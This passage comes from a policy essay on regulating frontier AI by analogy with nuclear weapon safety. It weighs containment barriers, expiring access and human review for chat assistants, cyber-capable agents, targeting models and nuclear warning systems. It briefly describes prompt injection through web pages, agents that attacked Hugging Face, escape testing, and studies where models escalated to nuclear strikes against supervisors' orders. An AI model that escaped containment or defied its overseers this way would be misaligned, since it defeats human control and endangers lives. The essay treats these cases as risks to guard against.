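Isolation and coded signals transfer best to frontier AI. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds about once in 10³⁸ tries, far less often than a guess at a stronglink's coded signal. The key must be out of the model's reach, because a language model receives commands and ordinary text through the same channel. A stronglink responds only to its code, but a sentence hidden on a web page can act on a language model like an instruction from its user.

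A system can also fail safely without human action. If the network access of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had expired every ten minutes, they would have needed about 360 renewals over the two and a half days that California alleges. As long as renewals weren't automatic, a separate system could have denied any of them without anyone having to notice the attack.

Software has no equivalent to the argument from melting points. A copy of a deleted model may remain on another server, and no physical law determines whether a model's monitor or its sandbox will fail first.

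Mathematical proof is the nearest substitute. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small access-control program never grants access without a valid key. *Affirmative safety* reports that the most common research problem for large models is proving that slightly altered inputs will not change the output, and that frontier systems have few formal guarantees of safety. Developers should therefore base their strongest claims on small, simple parts around the model, much as Sandia did with the parts inside a warhead.

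Such barriers work only where engineers can separate a dangerous action, such as sending data or firing a missile, from everything else the model does. This is one reason a single tier for all frontier AI would fit badly.

### Four uses and where each position would put them

| Use | Worst credible harm | Volume | What someone could prove | Cost of strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Usually harm to one user, but mass deaths if it helps someone make a weapon | Billions of conversations | How often it refuses, but hardly how much an answer would help an attacker | High, since delay affects every user |
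| Agent with network access and strong cyber skills | Damage to essential services | Thousands of copies at once | That barriers hold, but much less about what it will try | Moderate, mostly extra computing and slower work |
| Model that recommends targets | Deaths in each wrongful strike, repeated through a campaign | Hundreds or thousands of recommendations | Error rates for one kind of target in one place | Delay that may cost soldiers' lives |
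| Model in nuclear warning or command | Millions of deaths | A few systems | That it has no connection to launch, but little about its accuracy in a real attack | Low for a ban on launch decisions |

None of the writers above grades these four uses, but their arguments imply roughly these placements:

| Position | Chat assistant | Agent | Target recommendations | Nuclear warning or command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
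| Nuclear tier, developer proves safety | No release until the weapons risk is under the limit | No training or release without proof of containment | No use without proof of safety | Excluded, for lack of proof |
| Existing standards | Ordinary product rules, unless someone uses it for critical work | An integrity level for each barrier | Full military testing for that use | Full nuclear surety |
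| Tiers by capability and use | Low, with strict control of weapons knowledge | High | High | Highest, or a ban |
| Light review | Release, then correct faults | Release with monitoring | Field it, with a person approving strikes | People decide on launch, and AI helps with the rest |

People who think the nuclear comparison is misleading would want separate rules for the first three uses. In the fourth use, the model would be part of a nuclear weapon system, so nuclear rules apply directly.

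### The chat assistant

Almost all conversations are harmless, so the billion-task calculation exaggerates the problem. It should instead count the people who seriously try to get help with a weapon. Suppose 100 people do so each year, safeguards fail for 1 in 1,000 of them, and in 1 in 100 of those failures the model's help makes an otherwise unsuccessful attack succeed. The chance of an attack that would not otherwise have happened is then 1 in 1,000 a year. If such an attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year.

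All these figures are invented, and the risk may be much lower. But a chat assistant that only just met these assumptions would exceed the 1-in-100,000 limit a hundredfold, even without tools. Most of that risk comes from one narrow body of knowledge. Removing it from the model, or giving it only to vetted researchers, would burden the public far less than holding every conversation to a nuclear standard. A low tier with one very strict rule seems right for this use.

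### The agent with cyber skills

For this use, capability tiers and existing safety standards lead to nearly the same rule. The danger begins in training, so the tier has to apply then. Engineers can measure containment, so a regulator could demand Level 3 or 4 for each barrier, require access that expires automatically, and have an outside body run the escape tests. The strict position would also require proof that the model will not try to escape, which nobody can currently supply.

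A light review that relied on monitoring after release would be risky, because the 2026 incidents happened before release. The race argument is also weaker here than Stanley's phrase suggests. Barriers add cost but do not prevent a company from building a more capable model, and a rival that breaks into an American lab could steal whatever the lab failed to contain.

### The model that recommends targets

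People still approve the strikes in this use, so a weapon that acts on the recommendations can count as semi-autonomous and avoid the Pentagon's senior review. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the person who approves a strike may lack the time or information to challenge the AI's recommendation.

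Human approval is a safeguard with a failure rate. If a model is wrong in one recommendation out of 100 and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 1,000 recommendations lead to one wrongful strike. If rushed reviewers catch only one error in ten, the same 1,000 recommendations lead to nine. Reviewers who see only the evidence the model selected may catch almost none. The military could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting a few hundred false targets in exercises.

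Errors also build up when one system's output feeds the next. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where models transcribed and translated intercepted conversations to help identify targets. Another algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, all four are right only about 81 percent of the time.

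Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that statistical AI can give a very different answer after a small change in input, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. He would judge a system partly by whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's ability to learn from errors has weakened. In May its inspector general found that the office for civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

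The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would require covered systems to record how they selected targets and let operators take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The operational test office would check these systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

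Light review is easier to justify in battle, where speed can save soldiers, than for targets that planners choose days ahead. A sensible tier would require the planted-target test in both cases and allow light review only where a delay would put troops in immediate danger.

### Nuclear warning and command

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states the existing American policy on AI and nuclear weapons, which is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The safeguards include the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. The section doesn't ban AI and contains no test or penalty. It also endorses AI for protecting communications and warning networks and for modelling how weapons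 work.

Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning but leaves final authorization to people. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who wrote the section, described it more strongly in September 2026. They told President Trump that the United States "already requires" AI not to weaken nuclear safeguards and urged him to seek the same commitment from China, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*.

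The Senate committee's draft would replace this policy with a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The House passed its own defence act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so the ban was not yet law.

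Experiments give some reason to ban AI models from launching nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now old and the crises were fictional, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same. But a ban would impose almost no burden, and engineers can enforce it by leaving out any connection between a model and the launch system, so even a supporter of light review could accept it.

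Warning is the harder case, because a president can take every required human action and still be acting on a false alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and an AI warning system detects every attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Then about 99 alarms out of 100 would be false. Showing that the system achieves even that rate would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm.

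If a second, independent system with the same error rate also warned of an attack, the chance that the attack was real would be about 99 percent, because both systems would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if the same AI model interpreted the satellite images for one system and the radar signals for the other, a single flaw could trigger both alarms, and the chance could fall back towards 1 percent. A ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent this, so the warning systems would also need a rule against using the same model, or closely related models, to interpret both sources.
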